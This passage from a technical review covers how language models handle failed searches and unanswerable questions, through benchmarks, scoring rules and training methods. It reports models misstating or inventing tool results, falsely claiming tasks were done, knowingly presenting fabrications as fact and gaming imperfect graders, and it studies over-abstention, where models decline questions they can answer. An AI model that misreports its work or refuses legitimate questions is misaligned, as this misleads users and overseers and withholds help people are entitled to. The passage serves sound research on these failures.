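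OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still tracks the behavior, now under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The new name suggests that the behavior is convenient partly because a sum has no source page to cite. Before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI estimated how often it would deceive users and concluded that a very significant increase in misaligned behavior was unlikely. Williams and colleagues later measured how often it did so in real conversations. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

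| Behavior | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing results from a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to have done a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |

The first two rates roughly tripled but are still low, with false statements about tools in about one reply in 480. That rate is out of all replies, many of which probably involve no tool. The table doesn't give the rate among replies that follow a failed search, which must be higher and is what a user of a search assistant would want to know. The researchers also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, where a model has more chances to claim that it read something.

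The increase in false statements about tools probably came from the model rather than from a change in what people asked. To forecast the rates, the researchers took old GPT-5.2 conversations, removed the last reply, and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. This gave a forecast of 198.2 per 100,000, close to the 206.8 they later measured, even though the users' questions came from the GPT-5.2 conversations.

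The same method greatly underestimated calculator hacking, forecasting a rate of 1.7 when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Testing an assistant with a substitute for its real search tool could have the same problem, because the model may misuse only the real tool.

### Why models hide failed searches

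Three explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions.

One possible explanation for why assistants hide failed searches is that training rewards answers that look complete. OpenAI notes that a model can learn to trick an imperfect grader, even when its own reasoning shows uncertainty, because doing so earns a high reward. Guo and colleagues similarly blame training that favors helpful, fluent answers over ones the model can support. The same incentive leads models to guess when they could decline. If this explanation is right, we would expect models to hide failures even when the error message is clear, and to hide them more when the task demands an answer. We would also expect rewarding honest admissions to reduce the problem.

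Most of the evidence fits the explanation that models hide failures because doing so earned reward in training. Models gave definite answers just after logging that they had found nothing, and they hid failures more often when they had to use a fixed format. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks came with a large drop in deceptive replies. Calculator hacking is also easier to explain as a way to earn reward than as a misunderstanding, because no tool had failed.

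Ambiguous tool messages may be another reason assistants don't admit that a search failed. An error often reaches the model as one short line in a long record, with no instruction about what to do next, and Guo and colleagues suggest that models treat it as a minor glitch and carry on. If so, models should report clear errors more honestly than missing results that come with no error message, and better messages alone should solve much of the problem.

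Ten of the 11 models hid the problem more often when a file opened but lacked the information than when the file reader returned an error, with averages of 76.4% and 62.5%, though the second figure is still very high for an explicit error. In the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, a plain message that the search had failed usually made Qwen3-8B abstain but hardly ever made Claude Opus 5.5 do so. That experiment measured whether the models declined to answer, not whether they disclosed the failure.

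The remaining possibility is that the model loses track of what it has read. After dozens of searches, it might confuse a page it opened with one it only saw listed in the results, or treat its own earlier guess as something it found. If so, false accounts would become more common as a session gets longer. The model would report a failed search correctly right afterwards but misreport it much later, and its reasoning would show no sign that it was making anything up.

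Some findings count against lost information as the main cause of hidden failures. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models recognised useless search results at least 97% of the time when asked immediately. Telling models to report problems also reduced hidden failures by 33 to 48 percentage points, which would be hard to explain if they had lost the information. Anthropic found direct evidence in Mythos 5.1 using a tool that describes a model's internal state in words. In some conversations, the description indicated that the model was representing its statement as fabricated while presenting it to the user as fact. Those conversations came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had already flagged them, so they don't show how often this happens.

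One result is consistent with models failing to report errors because they lose track of them. When Guo and colleagues asked only for a download, with no second task, DeepSeek's rate of unreported failures fell from 90.0% to 70.0% and Kimi's from 90.0% to 76.3%, though GLM's hardly changed. The second task may have made the models lose track of the failure, or it may just have given them something more successful to report. The tasks were also shorter than those of a deep research agent, where losing track is more likely. A better test would place the same error message early in some long sessions and late in others, then ask the model what it had managed to read. Early errors would go unreported more often if the models were losing track, but timing would make little difference if they were producing whatever looked complete.

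## Measuring whether models decline unanswerable questions

Tests with broken tools measure whether an assistant reports a failure. A larger group of tests measures the simpler behavior of declining when the text the model received doesn't contain the answer. Such a test needs answerable and unanswerable questions, accompanying passages, a prompt that tells the model how to decline, and a grader that sorts the replies. Each of these choices can greatly change the result. GPT-4o declined 31% of unanswerable questions in one test and 94% in another that drew on the same set of questions.

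### Three measures and a useless system

Researchers use various names for the scores, but most of them come down to three:

- abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines;
- abstention precision, the share of the declined questions that really were unanswerable;
- the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions that the system declines.

Strictly, over-abstention means declining a question that the system would have answered correctly. Because a declined question leaves no answer to grade, tests usually count every declined answerable question as over-abstention.

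Suppose a test has 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| System | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, declined | Recall | Precision | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Cautious | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 90% | 43% | 30% |
| Selective | 14 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 70% | 78% | 5% |

A system that declines every question has perfect recall but is useless, so recall means little without one of the other two metrics.

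Precision has its own problem, because it depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If half the questions were unanswerable, the cautious system would decline 45 of those 50 and 15 of the 50 answerable ones. Its precision would rise from 43% to 75% with no change in its behavior, recall or over-abstention rate.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. *BERAG* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures, and counts declining as correct whenever the search misses the document with the answer. Under one of its scoring rules, a system that declines every question gets a score equal to the share of questions for which the search failed. The paper's own system made the right decision 93.2% of the time with one retrieved document and 83.3% with five. Some of that drop may come from the mix, since a search that returns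 only one document misses more often, which makes declining correct more often.

### Withholding the answer

The simplest way to make a question unanswerable is to withhold the text that answers it. Chen, Lin and colleagues did this for a test called RGB, described in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023). They had ChatGPT write questions from recent news stories, used Google to find web pages for each question, and separated the text that contained the answer from the text that didn't. To test declining, which they call negative rejection, they gave the model five documents, none of which contained the answer.

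One question was which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics. The correct answer is Norway. ChatGLM2-6B, a small model, should have declined to answer, but it used figures from a document about the 2018 Games and answered Germany. The best of the six models declined 45% of the English questions.

A model may still be able to answer from its training data when the relevant document is withheld. Chen, Lin and colleagues chose recent news so that the answers couldn't be in the models' training data, but newer models may have been trained on that news. A current model can probably name who won the most medals in 2022, and the test would mark that correct answer as a failure because it expects the model to decline. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026).

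### Questions the collection can't serve

Another approach leaves the documents alone and finds questions that they don't answer. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) collected such questions, partly by chance, for NoMIRACL, the dataset in *Knowing When You Don't Know*. Native speakers of 18 languages read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question. A search then returned up to ten passages, and the annotators judged whether each was relevant. If none was, the question went into the unanswerable set.

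One of these questions is "What does the AC button on a calculator stand for?" The search returns Wikipedia's article on calculators, which doesn't explain the button. This near miss arose without anyone designing it.

Llama 2 and Orca-2 wrongly said an answer was present for more than 88% of the unanswerable questions. Mistral and Llama 3 did better on those questions, but they erred on up to 74.9% of the answerable ones. GPT-4 had the best balance between the two kinds of error. The models only had to reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", so the test measures whether they recognize that the answer is missing, not what they would tell a user. Annotators judged only the retrieved passages, so some questions labeled unanswerable may have answers elsewhere in Wikipedia.

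Waiting for gaps to turn up is slow, and a company would want test questions about gaps in its own documents. Peng and colleagues have a language model write the questions using several methods, including their method of comparing a collection with fresh news. For a collection about Disney, one question asks for the date and time of the first Disney resort in Georgia, though no such resort exists. Another asks, "Is a pet allowed?", without naming a place. Three of the researchers checked samples of the questions and found that 92% fitted their intended category.

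The UAEval4RAG framework covers six categories, and the average score obscures large differences between them. With documents for a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o gave an acceptable reply 52.5% of the time overall, but the rate was 81% for questions whose answer was missing from the collection and only 17% for questions that lacked a necessary detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates for those two categories were 95% and 30%. Another category consists of harmful requests, so the average also includes refusals unrelated to missing evidence.

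Peng and colleagues also show what a strict prompt can cost. They tried three prompts on the multi-step MuSiQue questions:

| Prompt | Answerable questions right | Acceptable replies to unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Second version | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Strictest version | 16.0% | 88.0% |

The second version was a good compromise for most purposes. The strictest version, which a developer looking only at the last column would have chosen, gained another two points on the unanswerable questions but lost nearly two thirds of the remaining right answers.

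*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a working search product. A language model wrote questions from web pages, and annotators kept 2,366 of the questions. The search covered the web and, for some questions, private material such as company filings and the energy company Enron's emails. The annotators labelled more than 35,000 retrieved passages as answering the question, as merely related to it, or as outdated or irrelevant.

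The search found enough to fully answer a question about what Unrivaled, a new women's basketball league, offers players in the established American league. For 427 other questions it didn't, and the annotators wrote a reply such as "There is not enough grounding for an answer." These gaps were more common when the facts changed quickly or the question needed private documents, and both are true of the parental-leave question. The researchers also created some gaps themselves by filling part of the test with randomly chosen passages to make it harder.

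GPT-4o had the highest recall at 31.1%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash at 27.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 25.3%. Mistral had the lowest, at 5.2%. No model declined more than 3.3% of the answerable questions, but there were many more of these than unanswerable ones. GPT-4o's rates work out to about 133 correct abstentions and 45 mistaken ones, so about a quarter of its abstentions were wrong.

### Damaging a passage that has the answer

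*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of these tests, starts with a question and a passage that answers it, then damages one or the other. It has 176 methods for doing this. In one example, the original question is when the East India Company took control of India, and the passage gives 1611 as the year it gained a foothold there. The altered question refers only to "the company", and a new sentence in the passage mentions that the Dutch East India Company also had posts in India. The model should now decline because either company could be meant.

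The recipes cover six kinds of flaw at three levels of severity. The model should still answer at low severity, where the flaw is minor, decline at medium severity, and certainly decline at high severity, where the flaw is glaring and often a logical paradox. The answerable items also have odd texts, so a model can't pass by declining whenever a text looks odd.

Each model had to give either an answer or a code for its reason for declining. This separates noticing that something is wrong from identifying what it is. The table shows the average results of nine leading models on the medium- and high-severity items with a single passage.

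| Flaw | Example | Declined, right reason | Declined, other reason | Answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The name of the chief executive is absent | 88.1% | 0.4% | 11.5% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 82.7% | 5.0% | 12.3% |
| False premise | A question about a company's nonexistent Mars division | 53.2% | 42.5% | 4.3% |
| Opinion wanted, only facts given | Which of two paintings is more beautiful, given their sizes | 49.5% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
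| Ambiguity | "Bat" could be an animal or sports equipment | 31.4% | 18.5% | 50.1% |
| Wrong level of detail | A city's average income, given two people's salaries | 7.6% | 86.7% | 5.7% |

Ambiguity is the more serious weakness, since the models answered half of the ambiguous questions. The bottom row probably matters less, although it looks worse, because the models nearly always declined those questions. In 81.9% of cases they gave missing information as the reason. A user would find that explanation sensible, since a city's average income is indeed missing when only two salaries are given.

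The reason a question can't be answered matters when it determines the assistant's next step. An assistant that recognises an ambiguous company name can ask the user which company they mean. If it mistakes the ambiguity for missing information, it may search again for something it already has.

Muhamed and colleagues built 1,600 items with one passage each and 1,506 with ten. They tested more than 30 model versions, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives results for four of them, first with one passage and then with ten.

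| Model | Unanswerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined for the right reason | Answerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.1% → 53.0% | 73.0% → 36.1% | 32.2% → 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% → 70.3% | 62.3% → 47.4% | 36.7% → 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% → 94.0% | 51.8% → 39.9% | 62.8% → 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 78.5% → 52.1% | 52.0% → 26.2% | 17.8% → 32.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest at declining with the right reason when given one passage (73.0%), and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest when given ten (47.4%). With ten passages, GPT-4o caught nearly all the unanswerable questions, but it did so by declining nearly every question. Its precision was 71%, and a system that always declined would get about 70%, because about 70% of the ten-passage items are unanswerable.

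Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3.1 declined for the right reason about three times as often with 70 billion parameters as with 8 billion, but the older Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17% at every size. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens before replying raised its score by less than one point.

Missing information is the flaw most like a failed search. When information was missing, the nine models still answered in an average of 11.5% of cases with one passage and 56.9% with ten. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because a fact deleted from one passage may still appear in another. But an expert who checked samples of the missing-information items rejected only 6.7% of those with one passage and 13.3% of those with ten, too few to explain most of the difference.

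### When the test makes models look timid

The ten-passage items come from Sorodoc and colleagues' questions, so GPT-4o's results are odd. It declined 31.1% of the unanswerable questions on the original test and 94.0% on the altered version. The share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from 2.3% to 89.1%.

The answerable questions can't have been too difficult, since Muhamed and colleagues started only with questions that leading models had answered perfectly. The difference more likely comes from the setup. A prompt that lists several codes for declining makes declining an obvious option, while the original test calls for a long, comprehensive answer. Even at low severity, the altered passages contain planted flaws, and GPT-4o may have reacted to flaws that a person would have overlooked. The two tests don't show how much each factor contributed. Neither result is a good estimate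 of how GPT-4o would behave in an HR assistant.

Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws may not resemble the messier problems in real documents. Even the East India Company example is awkward, because gaining a foothold in a country isn't the same as taking control of it, so a careful reader might decline the original question. A model could reasonably decline the altered question for lack of information, but the test would mark its reason as wrong.

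Language models also did most of the quality control. Four of them wrote the alterations, and an item was kept only if all four approved it. Their approval rates differed widely. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, approved 99.0% of its own ten-passage items, while Claude Sonnet 4 approved 38.0% of the same items. Because approval had to be unanimous, the strictest model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, had the most influence over which items were kept. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote a quarter of the one-passage items, graded the answers to them and got the top score. It came fifth of nine in declining for the right reason with ten passages, so any advantage from writing and grading items was probably limited.

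### Models trained to reason

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at noticing that they lack a fact they need. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight. Some of the datasets supply a text to read, but the models didn't search for anything, so the test covers a broader skill than handling failed retrieval.

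Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 Distill, trained from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, trained from Qwen 2.5 32B.

Training models to reason made them less likely to decline unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science, where such training is supposed to help most. The unanswerable problems in those subjects were made by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Sometimes their working expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

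Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but the share of unanswerable ones it declined stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite, correct answers makes models less likely to decline, and one experiment supports this. They tested Tülu, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that it declined fewer unanswerable questions after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

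The main comparison covers only two pairs of models, both from early 2025, so it doesn't show that reasoning necessarily has this effect. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models, without a significant loss of precision. In OpenAI's own tests, the newer reasoning model gpt-5-thinking did somewhat better on this benchmark than o3.

### How the grader sorts the replies

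The grading method can change how the models rank. Chen, Lin and colleagues told each model to decline with a specific sentence. When they counted only replies with that exact wording, Qwen-7B-Chat had the highest rate of declining in English, at 31.0%, and ChatGPT had 24.7%. When ChatGPT graded the replies by their meaning, ChatGPT came first with 45.0% and Qwen had 35.7%. Exact matching penalised models for declining in their own words. Grading by meaning had a different weakness, because ChatGPT was grading its own replies.

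Model graders also make mistakes. In a sample that people had labelled, the one Kirichenko and colleagues used was right 88% of the time. Suppose it is wrong equally often in both directions:

measured recall = 0.88 × true recall + 0.12 × (1 − true recall)

If a grader misclassified 12% of declines as answers and 12% of answers as declines, a model that declined every unanswerable question would score 88%, and one that never declined would score 12%. The true differences between models would be about a third larger than the measured ones. A model's measured score could also level off well before the model stopped improving. For UAEval4RAG, three model graders agreed with people on 81% to 84% of judgments about whether a reply was acceptable.

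Partial answers are harder to score, because people may disagree about them too. In the parental-leave case, a good reply to the near-miss passage would say that the page gives 16 weeks but covers only people who joined before 1 July 2026. That reply answers a related question and declines the one the employee asked. It would probably count as an abstention under Kirichenko and colleagues' broad definition, which includes caveats and partial answers. But so might "I'm not certain, but you should get 16 weeks", which would leave the employee misinformed. Neither reply counts under Chen, Lin and colleagues' exact-wording rule. In RefusalBench, the model is supposed to give either an answer or a code, and the good reply doesn't fit either well.

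### Which tests are close to solved

By 2025, models handled some of the easier unanswerable questions very well. Kirichenko and colleagues report almost perfect recall on one small set of questions to which nobody knows the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave acceptable replies to 95% to 97% of Peng and colleagues' questions about things missing from the collection. GPT-4o identified missing information in 98.2% of the relevant one-passage items in RefusalBench, but this is less impressive because it also declined so many other items.

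The benchmarks as a whole were further from solved:

| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench, one passage | 73.0% declined for the right reason | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| AbstentionBench | 53% held back correctly | gpt-5-thinking |
| RefusalBench, ten passages | 47.4% declined for the right reason | DeepSeek-R1 |
| GaRAGe | 31.1% declined | GPT-4o |

All these models date from 2024 or 2025. Current ones may score much higher, but that isn't safe to assume, because a more capable model also has more answers in memory and may be more likely to use them, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in the experiment with deleted Wikipedia articles.

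None of the scores shows how an assistant would do with its own users, since few of the questions came from people who wanted to know the answer. Models wrote the questions for RGB, UAEval4RAG and GaRAGe, and annotators wrote those for NoMIRACL. The one-passage half of RefusalBench started from real Google searches, but models then altered the questions or the passages. Real questions are often unintentionally vague, and the share that the documents can't answer differs between companies.

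A company can build a better test for its own assistant from its search logs. It could take questions that employees have asked and run each one twice, once with the page that answers it and once with that page hidden. The runs with the page hidden would give the abstention recall, and the runs with it available would give the over-abstention rate. Private documents suit this method well because the model is unlikely to have learned their contents in training.

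## Scoring and training models to decline

Most well-known tests for comparing language models count only right answers, so a model trained to do well on them learns to guess.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, the student should never leave a blank, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average.

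Models do guess when they could decline. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing invented facts. A model that admitted ignorance would therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guessed. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds no clear answer, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

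*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) provides evidence that training leads models to follow the best strategy, which the argument alone does not show. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to search, rewarding it only for answers that matched an answer key, with a prompt that allowed it to decline. Before training, the model declined 47% of questions whose supporting passages the researchers had deleted from the collection. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14%.

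### The confidence threshold

The obvious remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

This is above zero, the score for declining, only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If c is 1, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If c is 3, the threshold is 75%. The table applies this to the parental-leave question, with invented probabilities for the assistant's answer.

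| What the search returned | Chance of being right | Expected score, c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July 2026 policy | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The page for people who joined earlier | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| A timeout message | 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, even a blind guess after a timeout is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the assistant should decline after the timeout but still give the 16 weeks from the near-miss page, because the new rules may have left that figure unchanged. With a penalty of 3, it should decline in both cases.

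The rule works only if the assistant can estimate its chance of being right. If the 2024 handbook made the assistant 95% sure that the answer was 12 weeks, it would give that wrong answer unless the penalty was at least 19. The rule also leaves out useful replies that are neither an answer nor a refusal, such as giving the 16 weeks and saying whom they apply to.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each test question. For a threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so the penalty at 90% is 9 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 at 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The model can then adjust to the threshold, and testers can check whether it declines more often as the threshold rises. They want these penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate honesty test has little influence if all the main tests reward guessing.

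### Tests that charge for mistakes

Meta's Comprehensive RAG Benchmark, introduced in *CRAG* (2024), already penalizes incorrect answers. It gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful one with minor errors, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one, then averages the points into a "truthfulness" score. (Corrective RAG, a method for replacing poor documents with web results, is unrelated but has the same acronym.) If an answer would be either perfect or incorrect, giving it raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be perfect. Requests for clarification and crashes both count as missing answers, so asking the employee which country they work in scores 0.

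In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) used a penalty of 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%. They put 1,000 questions to three commercial products, three times each, with a collection of one document per question. For 18 questions, the document lacked the answer. Any answer to one of these lost 4 points, even a correct one from the model's memory.

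| Product | Right answers | Declined | Score with penalty | Share of the 18 answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 | 16.7% |

Gemini ranks first on correct answers, and OpenAI ranks first when points are deducted for mistakes, although its lead over Gemini on that measure narrowly missed statistical significance. CustomGPT.ai, which employs the researchers, ranks last on both measures. It declined 11.1% of the questions when only 1.8% lacked an answer, so many of the questions it declined were answerable.

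### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The most direct way to make a model decline is to train it on examples of declining. R-Tuning, for example, finds the training questions that a model gets wrong, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and trains the model on the edited data.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, relabelling a question if none of 256 attempts was right. On Meta's benchmark with retrieved text, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 33.1%, and right answers barely changed. Without retrieved text, right answers fell from 40.1% to 25.8%, while wrong answers fell only from 44.5% to 39.5%.

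The damage was worst outside the training subjects. On school mathematics problems, R-Tuning made the model decline 91.3% of the time, and correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model had apparently learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of question, including ones it could solve.

The loss of correct answers can be much smaller. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent on example searches, 10% of which ended in declining. The share of its answers that were right rose from 53.0% to 59.3%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by only half a percentage point. But changing the proportion of examples that ended in declining gave little control over how often the model declined, which was about the same at 30% as at 10%.

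### When irrelevant passages cause over-abstention

Fine-tuning on questions alone also leaves out the retrieved passages, which can make a model decline when it shouldn't. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025, presented at AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues examined this with Qwen2.5-7B on Chinese questions and Llama-3.1-8B on English ones.

The researchers first asked the model each question repeatedly, without any passages, to find out which questions it could already answer. Then they added passages, usually ten, and either all were irrelevant or at least one contained the answer. The irrelevant passages came from a search and a reranker, so they resembled the question.

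In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model is asked when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. The model has learned the correct date, 20 February, but when given a passage about a bobsleigh event on 14 February, it replies that it doesn't know.

Without passages, Qwen declined 2.7% of the questions and none of those it could answer on its own. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 35.5% of the questions it could answer on its own, and the study's figures imply that it declined about 37% of the rest, so its ability to answer a question had almost no effect on whether it declined. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it never declined.

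This seems to contradict Joren and colleagues, who found that retrieved text made models decline less. But their models often declined when they had no text, while Qwen almost never did, so its rate of declining had little room to fall. Whether declining is a mistake also depends on the product. An assistant that may use only company documents should decline when all ten passages are irrelevant, even if the model could answer from memory.

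Irrelevant passages also made the models' confidence less reliable. Zhou and colleagues had a model answer each question 16 times and, in one of their measures, took the share of attempts that agreed with the most common answer as its confidence. They then computed the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer contributes 0.81 to the average and a right one contributes 0.01. Llama scored 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten contained the answer.

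The researchers then compared R-Tuning with training that put passages in the prompt. In one version, all the passages were irrelevant, and the model learned to answer if it knew the answer and otherwise to say "I don't know". In another, the passages contained the answer, and the model learned to always give it. The table shows the results for Qwen. The first three columns of figures are for ten irrelevant passages, and the last is for one good passage among the ten.

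| Training | Right answers plus correct declines | Known questions declined | Brier score | Known questions declined, one good passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 35.5% | 0.325 | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 45.7% | 67.8% | 0.408 | 6.6% |
| With irrelevant passages | 62.0% | 27.0% | 0.216 | 17.1% |
| With good passages | 40.0% | 0% | 0.204 | 0% |

R-Tuning improved the overall result but nearly doubled over-abstention and made confidence less reliable. Training with irrelevant passages did best overall when the search failed. But when given a good passage, that model declined 17.1% of the questions it could already answer, apparently because it had learned to ignore the passages.

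The model trained with good passages had the most reliable confidence in the table and never declined. A model can therefore have a good sense of how likely it is to be right and still answer everything, so the researchers let software use that confidence to make the decision. (Selective generation also decides outside the model.) Their mechanism works as follows:

1. The system measures the model's uncertainty without passages.
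2. It measures the uncertainty again with the passages and calculates the change: ΔU = uncertainty with passages − uncertainty without.
3. Thresholds on the first measurement and on ΔU sort the question by whether the model seems to know the answer, with or without the passages.
4. If it seems to know, the system answers. Otherwise, it applies a further threshold to decide whether to decline.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with a single uncertainty threshold, using only irrelevant passages. The model trained with irrelevant passages declined 17.6% of known questions, down from 46.2%, and its overall result rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. The original model declined 28.2% of known questions, down from 77.0%.

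The mechanism takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer each question both with and without passages. It would also probably fail on the near miss in the parental-leave example. The page for earlier joiners would make the model's answers converge on 16 weeks, so its uncertainty would fall, and the system would treat the drop as evidence that the passage had supplied the answer.

### Rewarding right, declined and wrong replies

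Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model tries a question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI similarly rewarded honest admissions when training with broken tools.

Wei and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values as Meta's benchmark apart from the half point. Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. If one attempt declines and another is wrong, their rewards are 0 and −1, so declining is above average and becomes more likely. It becomes less likely if the other attempt is right, because 0 is then below average. If declining were scored as a wrong answer, both attempts in the first example would get −1, and the model would learn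 nothing from them.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Meta's benchmark with retrieved text.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| Declining scored as wrong | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Declining scored as 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Compared with the reward that treats declining as wrong, the three-way reward reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points, which is a good tradeoff for most purposes.

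The value of declining can also be something other than zero. If it earns a points, the threshold becomes:

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

Wei and colleagues tried three values of a, with c at 1.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The researchers concluded that a reward of zero for declining is best, but their score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also gives declining zero points. If declining were worth half a point to users, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A developer should therefore choose the reward based on how much harm a wrong answer does in the product.

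### Rewards for search agents

If a search agent is rewarded for declining to answer, it can earn that reward without searching, so training can teach it to give up. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. When that amount is 0.05, the model should score better by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 5%. Yet a model that hadn't first been trained on example searches ended up declining 99.9% of questions.

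A flaw in the usual form of GRPO probably explains the collapse. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Yang and colleagues show that this division cancels the size of the penalty whenever every attempt is either wrong or declines. If two of eight attempts decline and six are wrong, the declining ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. The same arithmetic applies to a small reward for declining, so early in training, when few attempts are right, even a tiny incentive acts like a large one. When Yang's team trained a model with a penalty of 0.1, it declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, until they stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

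*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead controls when the model is rewarded for declining. It gives 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of the model's attempts at a question is right. Early in training, it mostly switches this reward off so that the model learns to search first. Later, it withholds the reward for questions on which the model's attempts still vary widely, since the model may yet find the answer. The table shows averages over four question sets for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

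| Reward for declining | Right answers, of all questions | Declined | Right answers, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 30.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% |
| Only if no attempt is right | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| Same, with the timing rules | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |

Ordinary training, with no reward for declining, gave 45.1% right answers, so the full method cost almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues set a separate reward for each question. They estimate p, the model's chance of answering it, from an earlier version of the model, and start from:

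reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

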